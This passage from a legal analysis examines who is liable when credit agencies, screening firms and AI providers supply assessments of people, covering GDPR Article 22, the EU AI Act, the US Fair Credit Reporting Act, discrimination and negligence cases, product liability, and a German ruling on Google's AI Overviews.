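Six days after section 37a came into force, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, set out its view in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). In its view, section 37a is only an exception to the ban on automated decisions, so an agency still needs a separate legal basis for processing personal data. Scoring that falls outside Article 22 because nobody relies strongly on the score needs one too. If the agency relies on its legitimate interests, it must weigh them against the person's, and it should take the limits in section 37a into account even if no automated decision follows.

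This makes the provider's legal position depend less on how its customers use the score. A bank that gives a score little weight doesn't make it a prohibited decision, but the agency would still struggle to justify building that score from someone's address. The authorities' view doesn't bind the courts, though agencies that ignore it can expect an investigation.

The authorities' second resolution deals with misuse. Some online shops run credit checks before customers choose how to pay, then hide the invoice and instalment options from those with poor scores. *Die Prüfung kam vor der Frage* (2026), a German blog post about the resolution, explains that the authorities consider this generally unlawful, even if an outside payment company does the checking. A shop may normally request a score only after the customer picks a payment method that carries a risk of default. The earlier check would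 be unlawful even if the score were accurate, because the shop had no good reason to make it.

The authorities also want credit agencies to design their products to prevent unlawful requests. An agency could require the shop's software to report the chosen payment method with each request, and refuse requests that lack one. This would stop a shop with badly configured software from running the check by accident, though a dishonest shop could still report a false payment method.

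Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions resemble the present exceptions, but a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a lender to automate its loan decisions, and a credit agency might argue that the lender's contract justifies its score as well. The proposal leaves "decision" undefined, so it would not obviously overturn the SCHUFA judgment. Agencies would more often be allowed to produce scores that count as decisions, but they would still have to explain them.

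### Assessments from outside the EU

Under Article 2(1)(c), the EU's AI Act applies to providers and deployers (the organisations that run a system) outside the Union if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This rule may cover the Lagos firm's risk scores for a European lender, even if the firm has never sold its software in Europe.

According to the Act's preamble, the rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Without the rule, a European company could send data to a contractor abroad, have a system there assess people, and receive only the results. Because the rule is tied to the output, it would apply to an assessment that arrives in a spreadsheet.

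The preamble limits the rule to output "intended to be used in the Union", whereas Article 2 requires only that someone uses the output there. Suppose the Lagos firm sells a score to a lender in Kenya, and the lender forwards it to a bank in Paris without telling the firm. The firm could come under the Act under Article 2's wording, but not under the preamble's. The preamble's narrower reading is fairer to the provider, who can't comply with rules it has no reason to think apply. But intention should include use the provider could easily foresee, because otherwise firms would have a reason not to ask where their scores go.

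The AI Act's heaviest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, design for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Systems that do only preparatory work can sometimes be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if they profile people. Scoring a borrower is profiling, so a credit agency can't avoid these duties by arguing, as SCHUFA did under the GDPR, that it only prepares the lender's decision.

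The AI Act's high-risk category depends mainly on what the provider intends a system to do, while Article 22 depends on what recipients do with the result. American law is closer to the AI Act, since a screening company's duties there don't depend on how strongly a landlord or employer relies on its report. A provider can understate a system's purpose under the AI Act, and under Article 22 it can fail to notice how heavily its customers rely on the results. The AI Act's list also has gaps. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the creditworthiness category, and the preamble excludes systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement category. The flag for undeclared political payments might therefore avoid the high-risk duties when the tax office uses it, even though a leak would be dangerous.

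The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the credit-scoring duties apply, people refused a loan because of a score have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

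Even after 2027, people who are scored may need the rule that treats the score as the decision. The AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain the part that a high-risk system played in a decision about them. A bank that runs a scoring system is clearly a deployer, but one that buys a finished score from an agency may not be, because it never uses the system. The agency does use the system, but it can say that the bank made the decision, as SCHUFA told OQ.

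## What must an American screening company do when it passes on a report?

American law mostly does not depend on whether a credit agency or its customer makes the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 treats the lender, landlord or employer as the decision-maker, but it imposes duties on both the company that sold the report and anyone who uses it, even someone who has signed nothing.

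The Act applies to "consumer reports" from "consumer reporting agencies". An agency is a company that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Agencies include credit bureaus and firms that check the criminal records of job applicants and tenants. A report is information from an agency about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life that helps a customer decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or something similar. A report can be a score or a list of debts.

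### From the request to the refusal

An agency may supply a report only for a purpose on the Act's list, such as a loan, a job, an insurance policy or a tenancy that the person has applied for. The recipient also breaks the law if it obtains or uses a report without such a purpose. An employer needs the applicant's written permission as well.

Under the section of the Act reproduced in govinfo's *Compliance procedures*, the agency must require customers to identify themselves, certify their purposes and certify that they will use the information for nothing else. It must also make a reasonable effort to verify a new customer's identity and stated uses. Intelligence services ask for similar assurances, but a customer who lies to get a report from a screening agency can face up to two years in prison.

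The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to make the information as accurate as possible. An agency with sound procedures does not break this rule just by making a mistake. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) describes a case in which a coding error allegedly caused a credit bureau to send wrong scores for about three weeks in 2022. The accuracy duty is easier to apply to a coding error than to a score that is calculated correctly but predicts badly.

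A company that buys reports to resell them must tell the agency who the final user is and why they want the report. It must also have procedures to ensure that it resells reports only for permitted purposes, and must require the same of any further reseller. These statutory duties work like a flow-down term in a contract.

A recipient that turns someone down because of the report must notify them and give them the agency's name, address and telephone number. It must also tell them that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, and that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. An employer must also send the applicant a copy of the report before acting on it. Hubrig complains that under German law people must lose a flat before they can learn how the scoring works. That complaint would apply to American landlords, but less to American employers.

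When someone disputes an entry, the agency usually has 30 days to investigate, and it must delete whatever it can't verify. If the person asks, the agency must also tell employers who received the report in the past two years, and other recipients from the past six months, about the deletion, but none of them has to reconsider its decision.

| Duty | Who has it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
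| Permissible purpose | Agency and recipient | A recipient who wants an accurate report for a wrongful use |
| Identity and certified purpose | Recipient certifies, agency checks | An agency that doesn't know whom it is supplying |
| Reasonable procedures for accuracy | Agency | A recipient who relies on a false report |
| Disclosure of the final user | Reseller | An agency that loses track of the report after an onward transfer |
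| Notice of a refusal | Recipient | An affected person who doesn't know that a report exists |
| Investigation and correction | Agency | Recipients who still hold the uncorrected version |

The Act can give a caveat legal force. For example, people who fear identity theft can put a fraud alert in their credit file. Experian, another credit bureau, tells customers in a notice that they then need reasonable procedures to satisfy themselves of an applicant's identity before they open a new credit plan. It also tells them that if companies in the same group share a report and one uses it to refuse someone, that person must still get a notice.

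These rules apply to the landlord, whom a software licence could not bind. Suppose a lender buys an assessment of a loan applicant from a reporting agency and emails it to a landlord. The lender has broken its promise to use the report only for the loan decision, and the landlord has obtained a report without certifying a purpose. If the landlord rejects the applicant because of the report, he must tell her and name the agency. She may struggle to enforce that duty herself, because most courts leave enforcement of the notice rules to regulators.

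The Act's main limit is that it covers only decisions about eligibility. The face match that led to Angela Lipps's arrest would fall outside it, because the police were looking for a suspect. A list of political donors compiled only for a security service might also fall outside it. If the provider had compiled the list to help banks choose their customers, the Act would probably apply, and the security service would have no ordinary permissible purpose for obtaining it.

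### Why it matters that the report was sent

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife tried to buy a car in California. The dealership requested his credit report from TransUnion, one of the three large American credit bureaus. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealership refused to sell him the car because American businesses generally may not deal with anyone on that list, and his wife bought it instead. Ramirez was not on the list. According to Midpage's *Sergio Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC*, TransUnion used a vendor's software that compared only names, and it placed false alerts on thousands of reports.

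Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 others with such alerts in their files. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Act and awarded the class more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) then held, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses during the period in question could sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 could not, although they had the same kind of alert in their files.

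People can sue in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm. The majority compared the alerts to defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim sees the false statement. It reasoned that an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files caused no concrete harm, just as an insulting letter causes none if its writer leaves it in a desk drawer. TransUnion also argued that it had called people only "potential" matches. The majority rejected this argument, reasoning that calling someone a potential terrorist does much the same harm as calling them a terrorist.

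Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. Nearly 23% of the class, 1,853 people, had their reports sent out within seven months. TransUnion had been equally careless with everyone's file, yet most of the class could not sue until the mistake harmed them. The ruling also made the mistake much cheaper for TransUnion. At the appeals court's figure of about $4,900 each, the 1,853 would receive about $9.1 million in total.

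*Ramirez* limits only the federal courts. In June 2026 a California appeals court let applicants continue a class action over background checks by CRST, a trucking company, although they might not be able to show a concrete injury. Proskauer's *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc* (2026) explains that the trial court had broken up the class because a 2022 ruling required such an injury. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that the state's appeals courts now disagree on whether it is required. An agency may therefore still face claims in some state courts over mistakes in files it has never sent out.

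### "The customer decided"

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an agency can't avoid its duties by pointing out that its customer made the decision. That defence matters much more under discrimination law, where many cases concern disparate impact. A rule has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on one group without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger flat in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in 2015, could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a product of the screening company CoreLogic. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and in April 2016 WinnResidential turned him down. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the authorities there later withdrew.

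Arroyo needed Mikhail's file to find this out. WinnResidential sent the notice the Act requires, but it never reached the family. CoreLogic first told her it needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, who was too badly injured to grant one. Later it agreed to accept a copy of the court papers making her his conservator, if the copy showed the court's seal, but she never sent one that did. She learned of the charge from WinnResidential in December, and Mikhail moved in the following June.

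In February 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for CoreLogic on every claim in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. It rejected the trial judge's view that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic. The Act prohibits anyone from making housing unavailable because of race or national origin, and a company can break it without being a landlord. But the harm must follow at "the first step" after the company's conduct, and it is not enough that the company could foresee it. Here WinnResidential's own decisions came between CoreLogic's conduct and the harm. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted, how far back to look, which staff could see the details, and whether to refuse an applicant.

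This is close to Hart and Honoré's view of an intervening act, and it rejects Feinberg's argument from predictability against them. The Second Circuit also counted it in CoreLogic's favor that the report told WinnResidential to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant". That caveat did not help Mikhail, because the leasing agent, who could not see the records, simply refused the application.

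The best argument for the Arroyos was that nobody at WinnResidential seemed to have exercised any judgement. In an earlier proceeding, the company had said it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. That looks like the strong reliance that made SCHUFA's score count as a decision in Europe. The U.S. Department of Justice supported the Arroyos on appeal and, in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, urged the court to set the trial ruling aside.

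The court replied that WinnResidential had set the policy of searching for such charges, and that CoreLogic had supplied accurate information. This is a good argument when the landlord controls a filter's settings, but a weaker one when only the vendor knows the formula behind a score.

The court also overturned the Arroyos' award of $1,000 plus punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It reasoned that Arroyo had not sent a valid document even after CoreLogic told her what it needed, so she couldn't show that the earlier, impossible demand had kept the file from her.

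*Louis v. SafeRent* concerned a score of the second kind. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays most of a tenant's rent. She had 16 years of good references from landlords. The building's management company turned her down because of her score from SafeRent, another screening company, and told her that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She and others sued in 2022, alleging that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by relying on credit history and ignoring the vouchers.

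In 2023 a federal judge allowed the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to go ahead. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. Under the settlement, SafeRent may not score applicants who use vouchers, or recommend that landlords accept or decline them, for five years unless an outside body that the plaintiffs accept has validated the score. It can still send landlords the underlying records.

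These limits address a mismatch between what the score measured and what the landlord needed to know. A credit history may help predict whether a person will pay a full rent, but a voucher holder pays only part of it. Withholding the score makes the landlord look at the records, whereas the warning on CoreLogic's report left that to the recipient. The settlement did not decide whether SafeRent or the landlord had caused the refusals.

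### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday. Every one rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal employment discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. As Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, Mobley argues that when an employer hands part of its hiring to Workday, Workday becomes its agent and is itself liable.

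Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory in July 2024 as a basis for the disparate-impact claims, though she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. As Mobley described the software, it did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. The theory offers a way round the argument that later succeeded for CoreLogic, because an agent by definition takes part in a decision and so may still be liable when someone else makes the final choice.

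An agent normally works under its principal's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's formulas. Chang answers that the right to control is enough. An employer can switch off features, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. But a customer can do much the same with almost any online software, so this kind of control does not distinguish an agent from an ordinary supplier. The distinction depends more on Chang's other test, which is how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision (none, for a database that only stores applications).

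In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination against Workday, which had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In 2026 Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reported. Judge Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal.

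On June 22, 2026, she also let most of the amended claims continue. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that California's discrimination law can apply to jobs elsewhere if Workday acted unlawfully from its California headquarters. She kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as employment gaps. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

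The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give them low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department argued in a memo that the employment regulator's guidelines on them conflict with the statute. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that such claims remain enforceable. Chang argues that the agent theory will survive because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", not on a regulator's guidance. Even if it does, Mobley would still have no regulator to investigate on his behalf.

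### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

A lawsuit filed on January 20, 2026, seeks to apply the Fair Credit Reporting Act to hiring scores. The defendant, Eightfold AI, rates job applicants for large employers. The plaintiffs, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, say that Eightfold gathers data about them from sources such as social media, and that they can neither see nor correct the rankings it sells to employers. Eightfold's customers include Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer reads their applications.

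The plaintiffs have to show that a score is a consumer report and that Eightfold is a reporting agency, but not that the scores are biased or that Eightfold made the decisions. If they succeed, employers would have to certify their purpose in getting a report, and applicants would get a copy before being rejected because of it. As under the GDPR, these rules would help someone whose profile contains a mistake more than someone whose profile is accurate but whose score is unfair.

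Eightfold replies that it sells software. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises Eightfold's July brief, in which the company denies compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports this position, arguing that a database company doesn't become a reporting agency by storing its customers' data.

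Eightfold also has a helpful precedent in the federal courts of the western states, where the case is pending. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), mortgage software had wrongly described a couple's earlier house sale as a foreclosure. An appeals court held that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that licensed the software to lenders, was not a reporting agency, reasoning that the lenders did the evaluating and Fannie Mae only made their tool.

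The dispute therefore depends heavily on where Eightfold's data come from. Eightfold resembles Fannie Mae if it only sorts what applicants and employers give it, but looks much more like a background-check company if it adds information it has collected itself. Regulators currently offer little guidance. According to FindLaw, the federal consumer finance bureau published a circular in 2024 that favoured applying the Act to third-party information in hiring, but withdrew it in May 2025. The suit was still undecided when Mills described it at the start of October 2026.

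### General-purpose models

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model usually doesn't supply reports about people. Its customers turn the outputs into assessments, so most of the Fair Credit Reporting Act's duties would fall on them. The software firm that uses Claude to assess loan applicants and sells the results to lenders would probably be a reporting agency. It would owe the accuracy duty itself, so it could not excuse careless procedures by blaming Claude. That gives it a reason to test Claude on data from people like the applicants and to ask Anthropic about known faults.

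Anthropic would probably not be an agency in this example. It runs the model on its own computers and so does more of the evaluating than Fannie Mae did, but it doesn't offer the service in order to supply reports on people. That argument would be much weaker for an AI company that advertised its model for tenant screening, whatever its terms said. In 2012 Spokeo, a website that sold profiles of people, paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had marketed them to employers without following the Act. Its terms said that it was not a reporting agency.

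The rule on naming the source would apply only in part. A landlord who rejected an applicant because of the software firm's report would have to name the firm, and the applicant could then contact it. But the landlord would not have to name Anthropic, and Anthropic's usage policy doesn't require him to either. Anthropic might therefore learn of a fault in its model only if the firm passed on the applicant's complaint.

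The right to dispute a report is hard to apply to language models. A credit bureau keeps a file, so it can correct an entry that wrongly lists a bill as unpaid. A model may keep no record of the applicant, and if it runs again on the same documents, it may word its judgement differently. To be able to investigate a dispute, the software firm would have to store each report with the documents it was based on.

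It is harder to say how the agent theory in the Workday case would apply. An employer that gives a model a list of required licences and asks which applicants hold them is using it much like a database. If the employer asks for the ten best candidates, the model also supplies the criteria, and its output strongly influences the decision. The AI company can reply that an agent must accept the task, and that it never knew the model was being used for hiring. This is less convincing if the company's usage policy names hiring as a permitted use and sets conditions for it.

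## Who pays when a recipient does harm with an assessment?

The screening statutes cover reports on people who want credit, a job or a home. Someone harmed by another kind of assessment, such as a gun alert or a diagnosis, has to rely on general civil liability, whose rules courts developed mostly in cases about accountants, banks, publishers and drug makers. If the assessment was wrong, the claimant usually argues that the provider was careless or sold a defective product. A claimant harmed by a recipient's misuse of a correct assessment has to show that the provider helped the recipient commit a wrong, which the US Supreme Court has recently made much harder to do.

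### Careless statements

In 1924 the New York accountants Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet that put a rubber importer's net worth at more than a million dollars, and gave the importer 32 copies to show to lenders. The importer was insolvent. The lender Ultramares relied on the balance sheet and lost money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants did not owe Ultramares a duty of care, because they had not known that this lender would use their work. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud if they had certified the figures without honestly believing them.

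Nine years earlier, Cardozo had ruled for a buyer of beans. The seller had paid a firm of weighers to weigh the beans and send the buyer a certificate, which overstated the weight, so the buyer paid too much. He wasn't the weighers' customer, but they knew he would rely on the certificate for this sale.

Many American courts now follow section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It makes a business that carelessly supplies false information liable for the financial losses of people who justifiably rely on it. Those people must belong to a limited group that the business meant to guide, or knew its customer meant to guide, and must have relied on the information in the transaction the business had in mind or a substantially similar one.

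English law has similar limits. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked the client's bank, which gave a favourable reference. The client then collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case, because the client's bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

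In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords refused to extend this duty to a company that had relied on the audited accounts of another company it took over. The auditors could foresee that investors would read the accounts, but the audit was meant to let shareholders supervise the managers, and Caparo had used it to decide what to buy.

These limits protect a provider from losses it could not have factored into its price. Suppose a software firm sells a lender 1,000 assessments of loan applicants at $5 each, and a fault makes 100 of them too favourable. If the lender loses $2,000 on each of those, it loses $200,000. If the lender also forwards each assessment to nine other businesses that each lose as much, the total rises to $2 million, while the firm has earned only $5,000. The firm could have insured against the lender's losses, but it didn't know about the other nine businesses,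 which paid it nothing and could have ordered their own assessments. This argument is weaker if the firm encouraged the forwarding, for example by building a "share" button into its product, because it should then have expected others to read the results.

The landlord who received a loan assessment by email would therefore probably have no claim if the tenant didn't pay. To succeed, he would have to show that the firm knew its clients passed assessments to landlords, and that a tenancy is similar enough to a small loan.

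All of these claimants lost money because they trusted a statement, but a rejected applicant is harmed because the lender trusted a statement about her. In *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords allowed a similar claim by a salesman who could not find work in the insurance industry after a former employer, without checking properly, told an insurance company that he was dishonest. The Lords held that an employer owes a duty of care to the person a reference describes. An AI company that assesses a stranger has no earlier relationship with her, so a court might not extend the duty that far. American law usually deals with false references through defamation law, which often protects a careless employer who wrote in good faith.

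Courts are less restrictive about physical harm. Under section 311 of the same Restatement, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable if the recipient's response injures third parties it could be expected to endanger. If police injure a student because of a careless, false gun alert, the student could rely on this rule without having seen the alert.

### Flight charts and a mushroom book

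A claimant who can treat an assessment as a defective product may not have to prove carelessness. In 1964 a passenger plane crashed into a hill near Las Vegas, killing all 29 people aboard. The crew had a landing chart from Jeppesen, a company that turns government data into charts for pilots. Two drawings on the chart appeared to use the same scale but did not. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product, although its words and figures were correct. Four years later, the same court held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure.

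The court took a different view in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after two people ate mushrooms they had picked and identified using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and both needed liver transplants. It held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It feared that liability for mistaken ideas would discourage people from publishing. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

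A gun alert or a sepsis score is closer to the chart, because a person acts on it quickly and for one purpose. The same language model that produces the score could also write a three-page opinion on an applicant's character, which is closer to the book. The Las Vegas chart is also a useful precedent for misleading presentation. An alert showing a 90% probability could be defective if that figure was far too high for the school that received it, even if it was right in the maker's tests.

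Product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property, so it would rarely help someone who lost a loan or a job.

### Warning the doctor

Makers of prescription drugs seldom deal with patients. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states apply, a maker usually fulfils its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. The doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the drug's risks for that patient.

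The doctrine assumes that a doctor makes that judgement. In 1963 a man in Montana took a polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic, where no doctor assessed him individually, and became paralysed. A federal appeals court held in 1968 that the vaccine's maker should have made sure a warning reached people like him directly. By analogy, a provider that sells the flag for undeclared political payments could more plausibly rely on having warned the tax office, whose inspectors check each flag, than on having warned the payment company, which suspends everyone flagged.

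An AI company that sells diagnostic software can argue that the doctor is its learned intermediary too. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued guidance that fits this argument. It holds doctors responsible even if their employer chose the AI, and requires them to explain their decision whether or not they followed the AI's advice. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reported that state boards are free to ignore the guidance.

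Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that liability should be shared and fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. That may be the developer or, as the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen suggested to Payne, the hospital that installed the system badly. Cohen acknowledged that suing developers is difficult.

The federation's position makes sense if a doctor can check the AI's advice, for instance by looking at the same X-ray, but less so if the system predicts a risk from hundreds of measurements and gives no reasons. A doctor who ignored several alerts that would have saved the patient would also be hard to defend before a jury. Doctors may therefore follow the AI whenever they are unsure, in which case the threat of liability weakens the independent judgement that justified making them responsible.

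### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to sue the maker of an AI system. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took every care. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026.

Anyone who suffers the harm can sue, with or without a contract. Suppose a hospital's triage software wrongly gives a patient a low score and she deteriorates in the waiting room. She can claim against the software's maker even if a nurse should have noticed the mistake, because the EU's product liability directive doesn't let a manufacturer reduce its liability by pointing to a third party's fault. The maker may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult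 for her to prove the defect or its effect, a court can presume them. It can also order the maker to disclose evidence in an understandable form, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

A wrong score does not prove a defect, however, because even good triage software will miss some patients. The software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, so a maker that knows nurses have ten seconds for each score can't assume they will take longer.

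The directive may revive the argument about charts and mushrooms, because its preamble says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The CJEU reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. An AI company could argue that its system's answers are information too. The website KI-Codex suggests a sensible distinction, that an AI output is not itself a product but may be a symptom of defective software. The patient would then sue over the triage program and use the score as evidence of the defect.

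Compensation under the directive covers injuries, psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The directive would therefore usually give the payment company's 495 wrongly suspended customers no claim against the flag's provider, and a rejected borrower would usually get nothing either.

EU countries have until December 9 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany then passed its law on October 8. Austria's justice ministry produced a draft in October, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026),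 in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until a country adopts it, so a person injured in a late country may have to rely on the old law. Judges must read that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people who sue over AI under ordinary fault rules, which can cover some financial losses. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act is a poor substitute for someone who wants compensation, because it lets people complain to regulators but does not create a right to damages.

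### Google's answer about a publisher

A Munich court had to decide in 2026 whether Google was responsible for a false assessment that its AI wrote about a business. In January, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a German publisher's name with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results, which began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

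On May 28, the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, because Google's AI had written the answer in its own words and made a connection that none of the linked pages contained. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges held that someone who makes a false statement is not excused just because others can check it. They added that the overview would be of little use if users had to check every link.

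Like the CJEU in the SCHUFA case, the Munich court worried about a gap in legal protection. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some work to disprove. The court thought a duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. Google could then have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

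The ruling is an injunction, so Google does not have to pay damages. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent law firm Grünecker, finds the Berlin view more realistic. But the two courts applied different laws, and the Berlin reasoning fits poorly when the AI has added an accusation that appears on none of those websites.

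### How far do disclaimers help?

The overview in Munich carried no warning that it might be unreliable, but warnings helped OpenAI in a Georgia case. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, doubted the answer and never published it. In May 2025 a state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The warnings helped because the journalist saw them and had good reason to heed them. They would have helped OpenAI much less if the journalist had emailed the answer without them to someone who believed it.

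A provider is best protected against claims by its own customers. Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that a substantial majority rule out negligence claims and cap damages. They also found that 51% require arbitration, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online terms in other industries.

A disclaimer can also defeat a claim by an outside recipient, as in *Hedley Byrne*, but English law has since required many disclaimers to be reasonable. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, which passed the report to the buyer. The surveyor missed an unsupported chimney, which later fell through the roof. The House of Lords found the report's disclaimer unreasonable because the surveyor knew the buyer would probably rely on the report, and could insure against mistakes far more easily than the buyer could afford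 a new roof. The Lords left open whether the same would apply to large commercial buildings, whose buyers can pay for their own surveys.

An affected person usually hasn't agreed to a disclaimer, so it cannot take away her rights. It may still weaken her claim by making it unreasonable for the recipient to trust the assessment. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can't use any contract clause to escape liability to an injured person. But a specific statement of what the software cannot do may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect from it.

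### When the assessment is right

These rules give little help to the 90 donors whom the flag correctly identified. A true statement is not a negligent misstatement or defamation, and software that finds the right people works as its maker intended. If the security service jails these donors, they would have to sue the provider for aiding and abetting the service. American law generally requires the helper to know about the wrong and give substantial assistance.

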